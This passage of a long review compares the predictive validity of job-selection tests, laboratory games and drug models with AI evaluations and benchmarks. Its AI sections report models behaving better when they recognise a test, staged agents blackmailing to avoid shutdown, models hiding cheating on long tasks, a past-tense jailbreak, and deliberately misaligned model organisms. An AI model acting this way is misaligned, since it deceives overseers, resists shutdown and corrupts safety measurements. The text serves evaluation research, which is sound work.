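Leaving out a correction is also an assumption, because employers don't hire at random. Sackett and colleagues calculated that under the greatest indirect restriction they considered plausible, the figure for cognitive ability would rise to 0.34, or to 0.36 if supervisors' ratings were also noisier than they had assumed. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to another group of critics, they support the correction whenever researchers have the necessary information, but most published studies don't say how the employees got their jobs.

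Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that uncorrected correlations are about the same in predictive studies (0.23) as in concurrent ones (0.21). If predictive studies had much more range restriction, their correlation should be lower. The similarity would count against Sackett and colleagues only if employers had used the scores to hire people. If employers never saw the scores, as in the government's predictive studies, range restriction would be small in both designs.

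Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, raise a different objection, calling the ranking of methods "flawed and misleading". They point out that two methods may have different uncorrected correlations because one predicts better or because one was more affected by range restriction. For example, if employers had mostly hired on something close to cognitive ability, cognitive tests would look worse than interviews even if both were equally good. Sackett's group replied later in 2025 that most of the objections were unrelated to its cautious approach to corrections. The dispute continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, support the continued use of cognitive tests.

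Sackett's case against Hunter's correction is strong because it follows from arithmetic, and critics would need evidence about how firms hired to refute it. The case for ranking structured interviews first is weaker because their validity varies a great deal between studies. The two reviews behind the average of 0.42 reported 0.37 and 0.45.

Newer data point to an even lower figure for cognitive tests. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Much of the older evidence is more than fifty years old, and the tests may have become less useful because jobs have changed since then.

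Tests may look weak partly because of how job performance is measured. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that job performance accounts for only a small part of the differences in supervisors' ratings, so even a good predictor of performance looks weak. The usual correction for error in the ratings accounts only for disagreement between supervisors. If two supervisors both overrate a charming employee, their ratings agree, so the correction misses the error. Such errors could even make interviews look more predictive than they are, because charm probably helps in interviews too.

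### Laboratory games

Economists use simple games played for money to measure generosity, trust and cooperation. In a *dictator game*, one player divides a sum between themselves and a stranger, who has no say. In an *ultimatum game*, the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In a *trust game*, the first player sends money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to return. In a *public good game*, players contribute to a shared fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally among them.

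Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people's choices in these games predict what they do elsewhere. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games, mostly with £10 at stake, and received their winnings from one game picked at random.

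The third session was a decoy in which participants chose between consumer products and collected £30, including coins so that everyone had change. On the way out, each met a research assistant who made one of five requests: to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes, 70% lent their phones, and between 33% and 58% donated, depending on the recipient.

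The researchers compared eight decisions in the games with six measures of behaviour outside them (the five requests, plus all donations combined). Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The games also predicted past behaviour poorly. Three of the eight decisions correlated significantly with the participants' reports of that behaviour, and none of those correlations was above 0.2.

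People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others, so the games did measure something consistent, but this consistency did not extend to the requests outside.

Each request involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) found an average correlation of 0.14 across earlier studies, about 40% of which were statistically significant. With 50 people, a true correlation of that size would be significant only about one time in six. If all 48 true correlations had been 0.14, about eight should have been significant, so the games probably predicted these requests less well than a correlation of 0.14 would imply. This calculation is rough because the correlations overlap. The average from earlier studies may also be too high, since researchers are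 more likely to publish positive results.

### What being watched changes

In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that people may act more generously in a laboratory than they would elsewhere. They represented a person's satisfaction with an action as

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

Here *a* is the action, *v* the money at stake, *n* the social norms and *s* how closely others are watching. *W* is the satisfaction from money, and *M* is the moral satisfaction or discomfort. Keeping all £10 in a dictator game gives the same *W* whether or not anyone is watching, but it may cause more discomfort if an experimenter will see the decision. Higher stakes make *W* more important, so people may be less generous.

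Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list Levitt and List's other concerns, which are that participants are seldom truly anonymous, researchers can't fully control the context, the volunteers may be unusual, and a game limits people's options and the time over which they act.

Experiments support part of this argument. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which even the experimenters could not find out how much each player gave, and around two-thirds of players gave nothing. List also found that sports card dealers in a controlled experiment usually supplied better cards when buyers offered more money for them. In ordinary trading at card markets, out-of-town dealers did so much less.

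Colin Camerer, another economist, replied in 2011 that the evidence for a difference between laboratory and market behaviour in List's data was statistically weak. He argued that laboratory and field results often agree when researchers match the two situations closely. Armin Falk and James Heckman had defended laboratory experiments more broadly in 2009, arguing that people are often watched outside laboratories too, and that researchers can vary how closely people are watched in a laboratory and measure the effect.

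If everyone gives £2 more when watched, a game exaggerates generosity but still ranks people correctly. The ranking becomes less accurate only if some people respond to being watched more than others. People who care a lot about their reputation may do so, and the same concern arises with AI models that can recognise a test. But these differences probably do not explain all of Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result. The research assistants made their requests face to face, so participants were watched in both settings, and the games still predicted badly.

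### Hypothetical choices and Swiss votes

A survey about hypothetical people can sometimes predict real decisions well. Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet with details of each applicant, such as age, education, country of origin and years in Switzerland, and then voted yes or no on each person.

In 2015 Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared these votes with a survey in which Swiss citizens judged invented applicants. They calculated how much each characteristic, such as coming from a particular country, raised or lowered support in the votes and in the survey.

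They also compared different question formats. A *vignette* describes an applicant in a short paragraph, while a *conjoint* question lists the characteristics in a table. Respondents saw either one applicant at a time or two side by side. The table with two applicants came closest to the real votes, with effects within about 2 percentage points on average.

That format was not the most realistic, because the real voters judged each applicant separately. One plausible explanation is that comparing two people makes respondents read the details more carefully. Respondents may also find it easier to act on a prejudice when the applicants differ in several ways and they can give another reason for their choice.

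This study compared populations rather than matching each person's survey answers to their vote, because the ballots were secret and the survey took place years later. The result therefore shows that the survey could estimate the average effects of an applicant's characteristics on voters, but not that it could predict how any particular person would vote, which is the harder task that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez set for their games.

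### Laboratory effects across psychology

In 2012 Gregory Mitchell compared laboratory and field results across psychology, using 217 pairs of average effects from 82 meta-analyses. A pair might be the average effect of setting goals on performance in laboratory studies and the same effect in workplace studies. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of about 0.64.

The correlation varied widely between subfields. In industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, it was about 0.89. In social psychology, which studies how people influence and judge one another, it was about 0.53, and roughly a quarter of the effects changed sign, meaning that something that increased a behaviour in the laboratory reduced it in the field, or the reverse. Across all subfields, about one effect in seven changed sign.

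For someone applying a laboratory finding, an effect that reverses outside the laboratory is worse than one that is only weaker there, because the intervention would do harm. Large laboratory effects held up better than small ones. Chance would produce some of this difference, since a small error is enough to change the sign of a small effect.

Mitchell's comparison is limited because the laboratory and field studies in a meta-analysis often differ in their participants and measures as well as their setting, and field studies have their own errors. The high correlation in industrial psychology also does not mean that the field's laboratory experiments can predict how an individual employee will do, because each data point is the average effect of a treatment or difference across many people.

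### Which similarities helped

Tests of people often predict behaviour better when their questions are about the setting where it occurs, such as how calm someone is at work rather than in general. In Sackett and colleagues' estimates, asking about work raises the correlation with job performance from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability, and from 0.10 to 0.21 for extraversion. Similarly, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) found in *The Validity of Employment Interviews* that interviews about what applicants would do in particular work situations predicted better than interviews about their psychological traits. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* treats it as a general rule that validity is higher when the test and the criterion measure the same thing.

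Work samples imitate the job more closely than any other test in the table, but they predict performance less well than structured interviews or tests of job knowledge. These averages come from different jobs and studies, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign that the most realistic test has a large advantage.

Questionnaires about people's past experiences predict job performance better when researchers score the answers by which ones went with good performance among earlier workers. The correlation is 0.38 with this method, compared with 0.22 when researchers score the answers by which ones they think should matter.

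The evidence is mixed on whether real stakes make a test more predictive. Laboratory games pay real money but predict everyday generosity poorly, whereas the Swiss survey had no consequences and matched real votes closely. Real money may matter less when the decision in the test is very different from the one it is meant to predict. A player who divides £10 that an experimenter has just provided is in a different position from someone whom a stranger asks for help.

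Tests also predict an average of many actions better than a single action. Whether someone gives to charity on a particular afternoon depends on their mood, how rushed they are and who is asking. If a game correlated 0.14 with each of 20 everyday acts of generosity, and the acts correlated 0.1 with one another, the game would correlate about 0.37 with their average. Supervisors' ratings have this advantage because they cover months of work, while each participant in the London study received only one request. But an average is little use to someone who needs to predict a single important act, such as fraud by an employee.

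## What carries over from drug models to AI systems

A xenograft experiment tests a real drug in an artificial patient, and a job exercise tests a real applicant in an artificial workplace. Tests of AI models similarly put a real model in an artificial situation.

| | Xenograft experiment | Job exercise | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Drug | Applicant | AI model |
| Artificial setting | Mouse with a human tumour | Exercise watched by assessors | Set of tasks or scripted scenario |
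| Real setting | Patient | Job | Deployment |
| Criterion | Survival | Performance at work | Useful work or harm |

A drug's effects depend on how the body responds, so testing it in a mouse replaces most of the process that produces the outcome in humans. An AI model's behaviour comes largely from the model itself, which researchers can test directly. In this respect, testing an AI model is more like testing a job applicant.

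### What makes AI tests easier to validate

A developer can test an exact copy of the model it plans to release. If the copy explains how to make a poison, the released model can too when given the same input. No drug researcher can be this sure that a result in mice will recur in people. The advantage disappears if the developer retrains the model after the test.

AI tests are also easy to repeat. Most mouse trials use only a few animals per tumour, but researchers can run an AI scenario 1,000 times, change one sentence and run it 1,000 times more. If the model misbehaves in 50 of the first 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its misbehaviour rate in that scenario is about 4% to 6.5%. Comparing the two sets of runs shows whether the changed sentence affects that rate. But repetition reduces only random error, so a precise estimate may still not predict how the model behaves in deployment.

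Outcomes arrive quickly as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A forecast about a common AI failure may take only weeks to check, while one about a cancer drug would take ten years. So far, people have made little use of this advantage. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) pointed out in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models could do. Developers also keep much of the relevant data private, and they replace their models so often that a result for one generation may soon be out of date.

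### What makes them harder to validate

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a mouse cannot tell that it is in an experiment. This can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of real cases and model B in 2%, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If A recognises 90% of tests and B recognises 20%, A will misbehave in 0.5% of tests and B in 1.6%. A will therefore appear to misbehave about a third as often as B, although in real cases it misbehaves two and a half times as often. A test could also overstate the danger, if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a story and does things it would not do to real people.

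Developers can also train their models to do well on the tests, which can weaken the link between scores and real performance. The same thing happens when chemists optimise a compound for an assay. Salaudeen and colleagues compare training models for the tests to "teaching to the test" in schools.

Few AI models are available to compare, and many are closely related. Suppose a researcher has four models from each of five developers, and the results of models from the same developer correlate at 0.8. The 20 models then provide roughly as much information as six unrelated ones. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.7 between test scores and real outcomes has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.96. Even models from different developers may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed systems process information in similar ways.

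General progress can also make a test look more predictive than it is. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two measures will correlate across several years of models, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of different ages. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a fairer check. Because a model and its close successor are similar, a test validated on the first is more likely to work on the second than a mouse test is to work on a drug with a new mechanism.

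Users also change the system after release. Every AI agent has a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model information, connects it to tools and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, a scaffold raised the share of solutions to machine-learning problems that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. These were older models, but outsiders still build most scaffolds, and a developer cannot test them all. A test with a weak scaffold tends to underestimate what the model can do.

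The worst harms may be too rare to count. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one in a million conversations, researchers would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Even then, a service with ten million conversations a day could have up to ten failures a day. Running millions of tests is practical for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent several hours. If most models have no recorded cases of a harm, researchers can't calculate how well a test ranks the models on that harm.

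Together, these differences make AI tests better than mouse experiments at showing that something can happen and at forecasting common failures. The differences help much less with rare harms, or with models that behave well only when they detect a test.

### Describing a situation to a model

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these answers do not show how an agent built on the same model would behave.

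In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. A real agent at the company would see a fire safety policy, messages about lunch, a folder of deployment files and a cheerful email about the new version. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer a choice of answers. The agent would have to work out that the email concerned it, think of copying itself and do so in many steps, adjusting as it went. It might also have a memory and a long-term plan, which a model answering one question lacks.

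Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model (one with tendencies its developers did not want) behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

A questionnaire could still predict a model's behaviour if the model responded to a description as it would to the real situation. This seems unlikely, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. A questionnaire could also work if the model correctly predicted its own behaviour and reported the prediction honestly. After suitable training, models can predict some simple features of their own answers, such as the second character, better than other models can. Predicting what they would do over hours of work with unfamiliar tools is much harder, and a model might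 also tailor its answer to what people want to hear.

People's answers to hypothetical questions also sometimes fail to predict their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which answers to moral dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict what participants did in a real dilemma. In another, answers differed more from behaviour when the description gave less context. But the survey about Swiss citizenship applications closely matched real votes on average.

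The objection is convincing against using a questionnaire to estimate how often an agent will misbehave, but weaker against using one to rank models. If every model misbehaved three times as often when acting as an agent, the questionnaire would give the wrong rates but the right order. Much of the evidence shows that scaffolds change how well models perform, which doesn't necessarily change their ranking. Researchers can also reduce the effect of wording by asking the same question in fifty ways and counting how often the model chooses each action.

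Most of the evidence also compares one constructed test with another. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which agents used blackmail in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down, but researchers had staged that situation too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such findings are easy to misread because the researchers deliberately introduce threats and conflicting instructions. An agent test resembles deployment more than a questionnaire does, but this does not show that it predicts behavior in deployment better.

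Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. Their best reply to the point about rankings is that people who use a questionnaire to judge agents should show that it works. That is reasonable, because the differences are large and researchers could test the same models both by questionnaire and as agents.

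### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues apply a similar concern to AI testing as a whole. Their report, which drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons:

- Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut.
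- Good benchmark scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users.
- Nobody can anticipate every way in which a system will fail. In one study, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

To support the second reason, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment. The benchmarks did miss a serious change, but the researchers created and measured that change themselves, so a better test could presumably have found it before release.

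They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that a high score does not rule out harm, but almost any system would make some mistakes in so many interactions. One unsafe response per 1,000 interactions would produce more than 300. To find out whether the benchmark predicted safety, researchers would need to compare several models and check whether those with higher scores gave unsafe responses less often.

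The term "evaluation gap" covers two problems. Some tests exaggerate every model's usefulness to the same degree, and others rank the models in the wrong order. Recalibration can correct only the first problem. Bengio and colleagues give good reasons to expect both, but their examples do not show how large either one is. Their caution is still justified, because companies and governments partly rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model. A company that treats a good score as evidence of safety is assuming that scores predict safety, which it may never have measured.

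### Matching the claim to the evidence

One response is to claim less. Salaudeen and colleagues ask evaluators to state exactly what they are claiming, whether the claim concerns a measurable criterion or a construct such as reasoning, and whether it is about the same thing the test measured. If not, the evaluator needs evidence for each step from the test result to the claim.

In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, co-author Anka Reuel discusses a score of 87% that the developer Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented this as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. One user might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. The homework claim needs far less extra evidence than the claims about graduate-level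 reasoning and research papers. Reuel doubts that the questions measure graduate-level reasoning, since they cover only three subjects and a model may be able to pick the right answer without reasoning.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the same idea as a formula:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for a set of extra assumptions, *I* for the conclusion, and ∧ for "and". Evaluators should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

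Even the simplest conclusion, that a model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind, needs some assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions, though weaker versions may be enough:

- The test questions are independent of the model, so the developer has not trained on them.
- The questions are independent random samples from the same population.
- There are enough questions to make the estimate precise.

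Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 500 safety scenarios. If these conditions hold, its rate in further scenarios from the same source is probably between about 1% and 4%. The evaluator could claim the same rate for deployment only if the scenarios also represented real use, the tools were the same, and the agent behaved no differently when it recognised a test. Nobody has a list of all future uses from which to draw a random sample. The evaluator can therefore claim only that this version, with these tools, misbehaves at about that rate in scenarios like these. This states the test's domain of validity, as Scannell and colleagues recommend for drug models.

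These frameworks identify missing evidence but don't supply it. A developer could publish a careful list of assumptions and then make the same broad claim as before. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to require developers to justify their assumptions to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

Evaluators often test a model on an easier substitute for a dangerous task and treat failure as a sign of safety. This rests on an especially demanding assumption, that success on the substitute is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If a model fails the substitute but can do the dangerous task another way, the test will wrongly suggest that it is safe. In drug-testing terms, the substitute needs a sensitivity close to 100%. The study of 39 cancer drugs showed that a handful of failed candidates can establish little about a test's sensitivity.

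Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule could stop a lot of development. They would accept this because the possible harm is catastrophic. For less severe risks, drug trials may be a better guide. Companies give the drug to a few people first and expand the trial only if the results are good. Releasing an AI model in stages is similar, though it cannot protect against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

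These frameworks matter most where a score has legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, a finding that brings additional obligations. If the benchmarks do not track risk, regulators may impose those obligations on the wrong models.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes deliberately train an AI model to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. They call such a model a *model organism*. In biology, the term usually means a widely studied species, such as the laboratory mouse, but the AI version is more like a mouse bred to develop a particular disease.

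*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a simple way to train a model that agrees with users too readily. In every training example, the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The researchers then check whether the trained model also confirms incorrect answers. Other researchers train a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The model may then behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

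Model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a bad tendency, are the closest parallel to transplanted tumours, because researchers are not testing the system that people will use. The model organism takes the place of the tumour in the mouse, and a safety technique, such as a way to detect or remove a bad tendency, often takes the place of the drug. The outcome to predict is whether the technique works on a model that became misaligned without anyone intending it.

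#### The case for using them

Model organisms are useful mainly because researchers know what is wrong with them. This lets researchers measure how often a safety test detects the problem, which is difficult with ordinary models, whose faults are unknown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend this measurement as a basic check. If a test cannot detect a model trained to be dangerous, passing it is not good evidence that another model is safe.

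*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a check like this for a multiple-choice test of misalignment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time under normal instructions, and 99% of the time when asked to choose what a misaligned AI would. Models also scored much worse after emergent-misalignment training. The GPT-5.2 result shows mainly that the right answers were obvious. The result for the retrained models is more useful, but it shows only that the test can detect a large change, much like showing that a liver model can distinguish a well-known poison from a vitamin.

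A single clear case in a model organism can also show that a problem is possible, provided the training method is realistic. Researchers can try to copy a developer's real training process, whereas biologists cannot rerun the years in which a patient's cancer developed.

A comment on the forum post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms meant to resemble a real case from worst-case organisms, which are meant to be at least as hard to deal with as any real case. If a technique can find a hidden goal in a worst-case organism, it should find one in a real model too. This holds only if the organism is at least as hard in every way that matters. A goal that researchers added in a short burst of training might leave an unusually obvious trace inside the model. The technique would then look better than it is, as drugs do when researchers test them on tumours chosen because they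 respond readily.

#### The case against relying on them

Two model organisms with the same bad behaviour may be quite different inside. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the results of techniques for examining a model's internal workings depended strongly on how researchers had trained the organism. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), the effect of the training method was also unpredictable, so researchers cannot simply correct for it.

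*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example of how a treatment can fail to transfer. The researchers trained copies of one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on either bad medical advice or insecure code. In each copy, they identified a pattern of internal activity that went with misbehaviour. The medical copy misbehaved less when they removed its own pattern, but significantly more when they removed the code copy's pattern instead. A technique developed only on the code copy could therefore have made the medical copy worse, even though both started from the same model and had nominally the same problem.

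An organism may also lose its fault when researchers train it more like a real product. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly then behaved worse in situations like those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. These are early results from one model, but they suggest that researchers should check an organism after the full training process, not just after the step that created the fault.

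Some researchers want to make model organisms more natural. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, argues for this, and *How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether an organism's internal activity and written reasoning look normal. Making organisms more natural should remove some obvious artefacts. But resemblance does not guarantee predictive validity in drug models, and naturalness alone would not show that a technique will work elsewhere.

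Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and similar behaviour need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to decide on deployment or regulation. For model organisms, this standard seems right when the claim is about how common a problem is or which treatment works best. It is too strict when the claim is only that a safety test misses a known fault, because one model organism can establish that.

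Defenders can reply that no cancer researcher would rely on a single xenograft either. A technique that works on many model organisms, made by different methods from different models, is more likely to work on a real case. Researchers can also compare the organisms with faults they did not create. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models often cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and don't make this clear in their output. This evidence comes from one user's experience, not a controlled study, but such cases could provide the real outcomes that research on model organisms mostly lacks.

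### Questions that real outcomes could answer

The comparison with drug models raises several questions that researchers could answer by matching test results with records of real use:

- Among models released at about the same time, do those with better benchmark scores also do better on real work?
- Do models rank in the same order when they answer questions about a situation and when they act in it as agents?
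- When a test finds that a model misbehaves at a certain rate, how does that compare with the rate after release, and is the ratio similar for the next model?
- Do tests predict less well for models that recognise them more often?
- Does a test's correlation with real outcomes fall after developers start training for it?
- Do forecasts based on safety tests beat the simple forecast that a new model will behave like the one it replaces?
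- Do the safety techniques that work best on model organisms also work best on faults that nobody created on purpose?

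## AI benchmarks checked against other tests

The easiest way to check a benchmark is to give the same models a second test, with unseen or more realistic tasks, and see whether the models rank in the same order. Researchers can do this without involving users or waiting for outcomes. But the evidence is weak because the second test is also constructed, as xenografts were when researchers checked the hollow fibre assay against them.

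Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.7 with a realistic test, and the realistic test correlates 0.7 with performance at work. The benchmark's correlation with performance at work could be anywhere from about 0 to 1, because the benchmark and work performance may be related to different parts of what the realistic test measures. A weak correlation between the benchmark and the realistic test would be a reason to doubt the benchmark, although the realistic test could be the flawed one.

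### How often researchers check their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and even an argument that the tasks reflected what users want counted as evidence. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

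Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, even though a gap of five percentage points between two models on 200 questions can easily be due to chance.

The source of a benchmark's questions can limit what it predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition whose questions some benchmarks reuse. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

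The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. They also reflect only what researchers reported, and a benchmark that nobody checked could still predict well.

### Commonsense benchmarks and outside tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared models' scores on four well-known tests of common sense with their results on eight outside tasks, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a person wrongly believes. The four tests include HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande, in which it works out what an ambiguous word refers to. The study covered 23 publicly downloadable models from six families.

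The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight outside tasks, the one about false beliefs and one about how objects change during a sequence of events. WinoGrande correlated 0.88 with the false-belief task. Some benchmarks correlated negatively with a task about what speakers imply without saying it. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed by six places from its rank on an outside task, compared with about 7.7 places for two unrelated rankings of 23 models.

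#### Separating common sense from general ability

Even the high correlations may have little to do with common sense, since most AI scores rise together as models improve. To find out whether a benchmark adds anything, researchers can calculate a *partial correlation*, which removes the part that general ability explains:

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>bt</sub> − *r*<sub>bg</sub>*r*<sub>tg</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>bg</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>tg</sub>²))

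Suppose a common-sense benchmark and an outside task each correlate 0.8 with models' general ability and 0.7 with each other. Controlling for general ability, the correlation between the benchmark and the task is only 0.17. Someone who already knows how capable the models are in general would learn little from the benchmark about how they will do on the task. The benchmark could still help someone with no other information, but calling it a test of common sense would be misleading.

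After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for each model's size, family and scores on three benchmarks of other abilities, such as grammar and mathematics, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with 23 models and so many adjustments, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

They also tried to predict each model family's results from those of the other five. For the false-belief task, a formula that used only size and the three other benchmarks did worse than predicting the same average score for every model (*R*² = −0.28). Adding the commonsense scores raised *R*² to 0.48. For the task about changing objects, *R*² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Improvements on other tasks were smaller or depended on the scoring method, and no formula predicted the sarcasm results.

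The commonsense scores therefore contain some useful information for at least two tasks. But some of that information may reflect general ability that the three other benchmarks measured badly. Those two tasks are also the most like the benchmarks, since a model has to pick the option that fits a described situation.

### A contest with hidden tasks

A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of AI systems by their benchmark scores. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that such rankings often do not hold on new tasks. As evidence, they cite a contest with 149 teams in which public and hidden rankings correlated at −0.13 on one track.

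The figure is correct, but it comes from only 13 teams. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. All teams used the same language model, so the contest compared the software around it. On the execution track, where teams improved how an agent carried out a fixed plan, the organisers scored entries on 11 public tasks. They then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving other types of equipment.

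The public and hidden sets had 11 tasks each, so each task was worth about nine percentage points. The 13 teams had five distinct public scores between them, so many were tied and a single task could move a team several places. The public leader's scores correspond to 8 public tasks and 5 hidden ones. Two other teams went from 5 public tasks to 7 hidden ones.

Luck alone could produce changes like these. If the teams' true success rates averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the outcome of each task were independent, luck would add random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points to each score. Two sets of tasks that tested exactly the same ability would then correlate only about 0.3. With 13 teams, the observed correlation would be negative about one time in six.

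Choosing each team's best public entry also favors lucky entries. If a team submits ten agents that each solve half of such tasks on average, and their results are independent, its best score will average 8 out of 11. Real entries from one team share much of their code, so the effect is smaller. The average score on this track fell by only 1.4 points on the hidden tasks, which suggests that selection did not inflate scores much, unless the hidden tasks were easier.

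The evidence is too weak to support the conclusion by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that the public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only", although it later counts the same figure as partial support for its argument. The result shows that 11 tasks are too few to rank 13 similar teams, but it doesn't show whether a longer test would have predicted the hidden results.

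*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also describes an agent test in which the success rate was 84% on tasks about bearings but 43% on tasks about motors. When the questions were vague, like those a machine operator might ask, success fell from 81% to 49%. These drops show that a score from one setting can greatly overstate performance in another. The ranking of agents might still stay the same, because every agent might do worse on motors.

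As a remedy, the paper ranks agents by "predictive validity", using a formula that rewards a high average score and subtracts points for inconsistent results. This may be a sensible way to choose an agent, but it applies the term to agents rather than tests. The paper acknowledges that it has no data on real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent's decisions.

### Whether tests of one property agree

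If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. They should also agree with each other more than with benchmarks that measure something else. Psychologists call the first requirement *convergent validity* and the second *discriminant validity*.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They left out eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, grouped the rest by the property each was meant to measure, and compared the model rankings they produced.

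The capability benchmarks passed only the first check. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, but often correlated just as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks may measure general ability under different names, as the commonsense benchmarks probably do.

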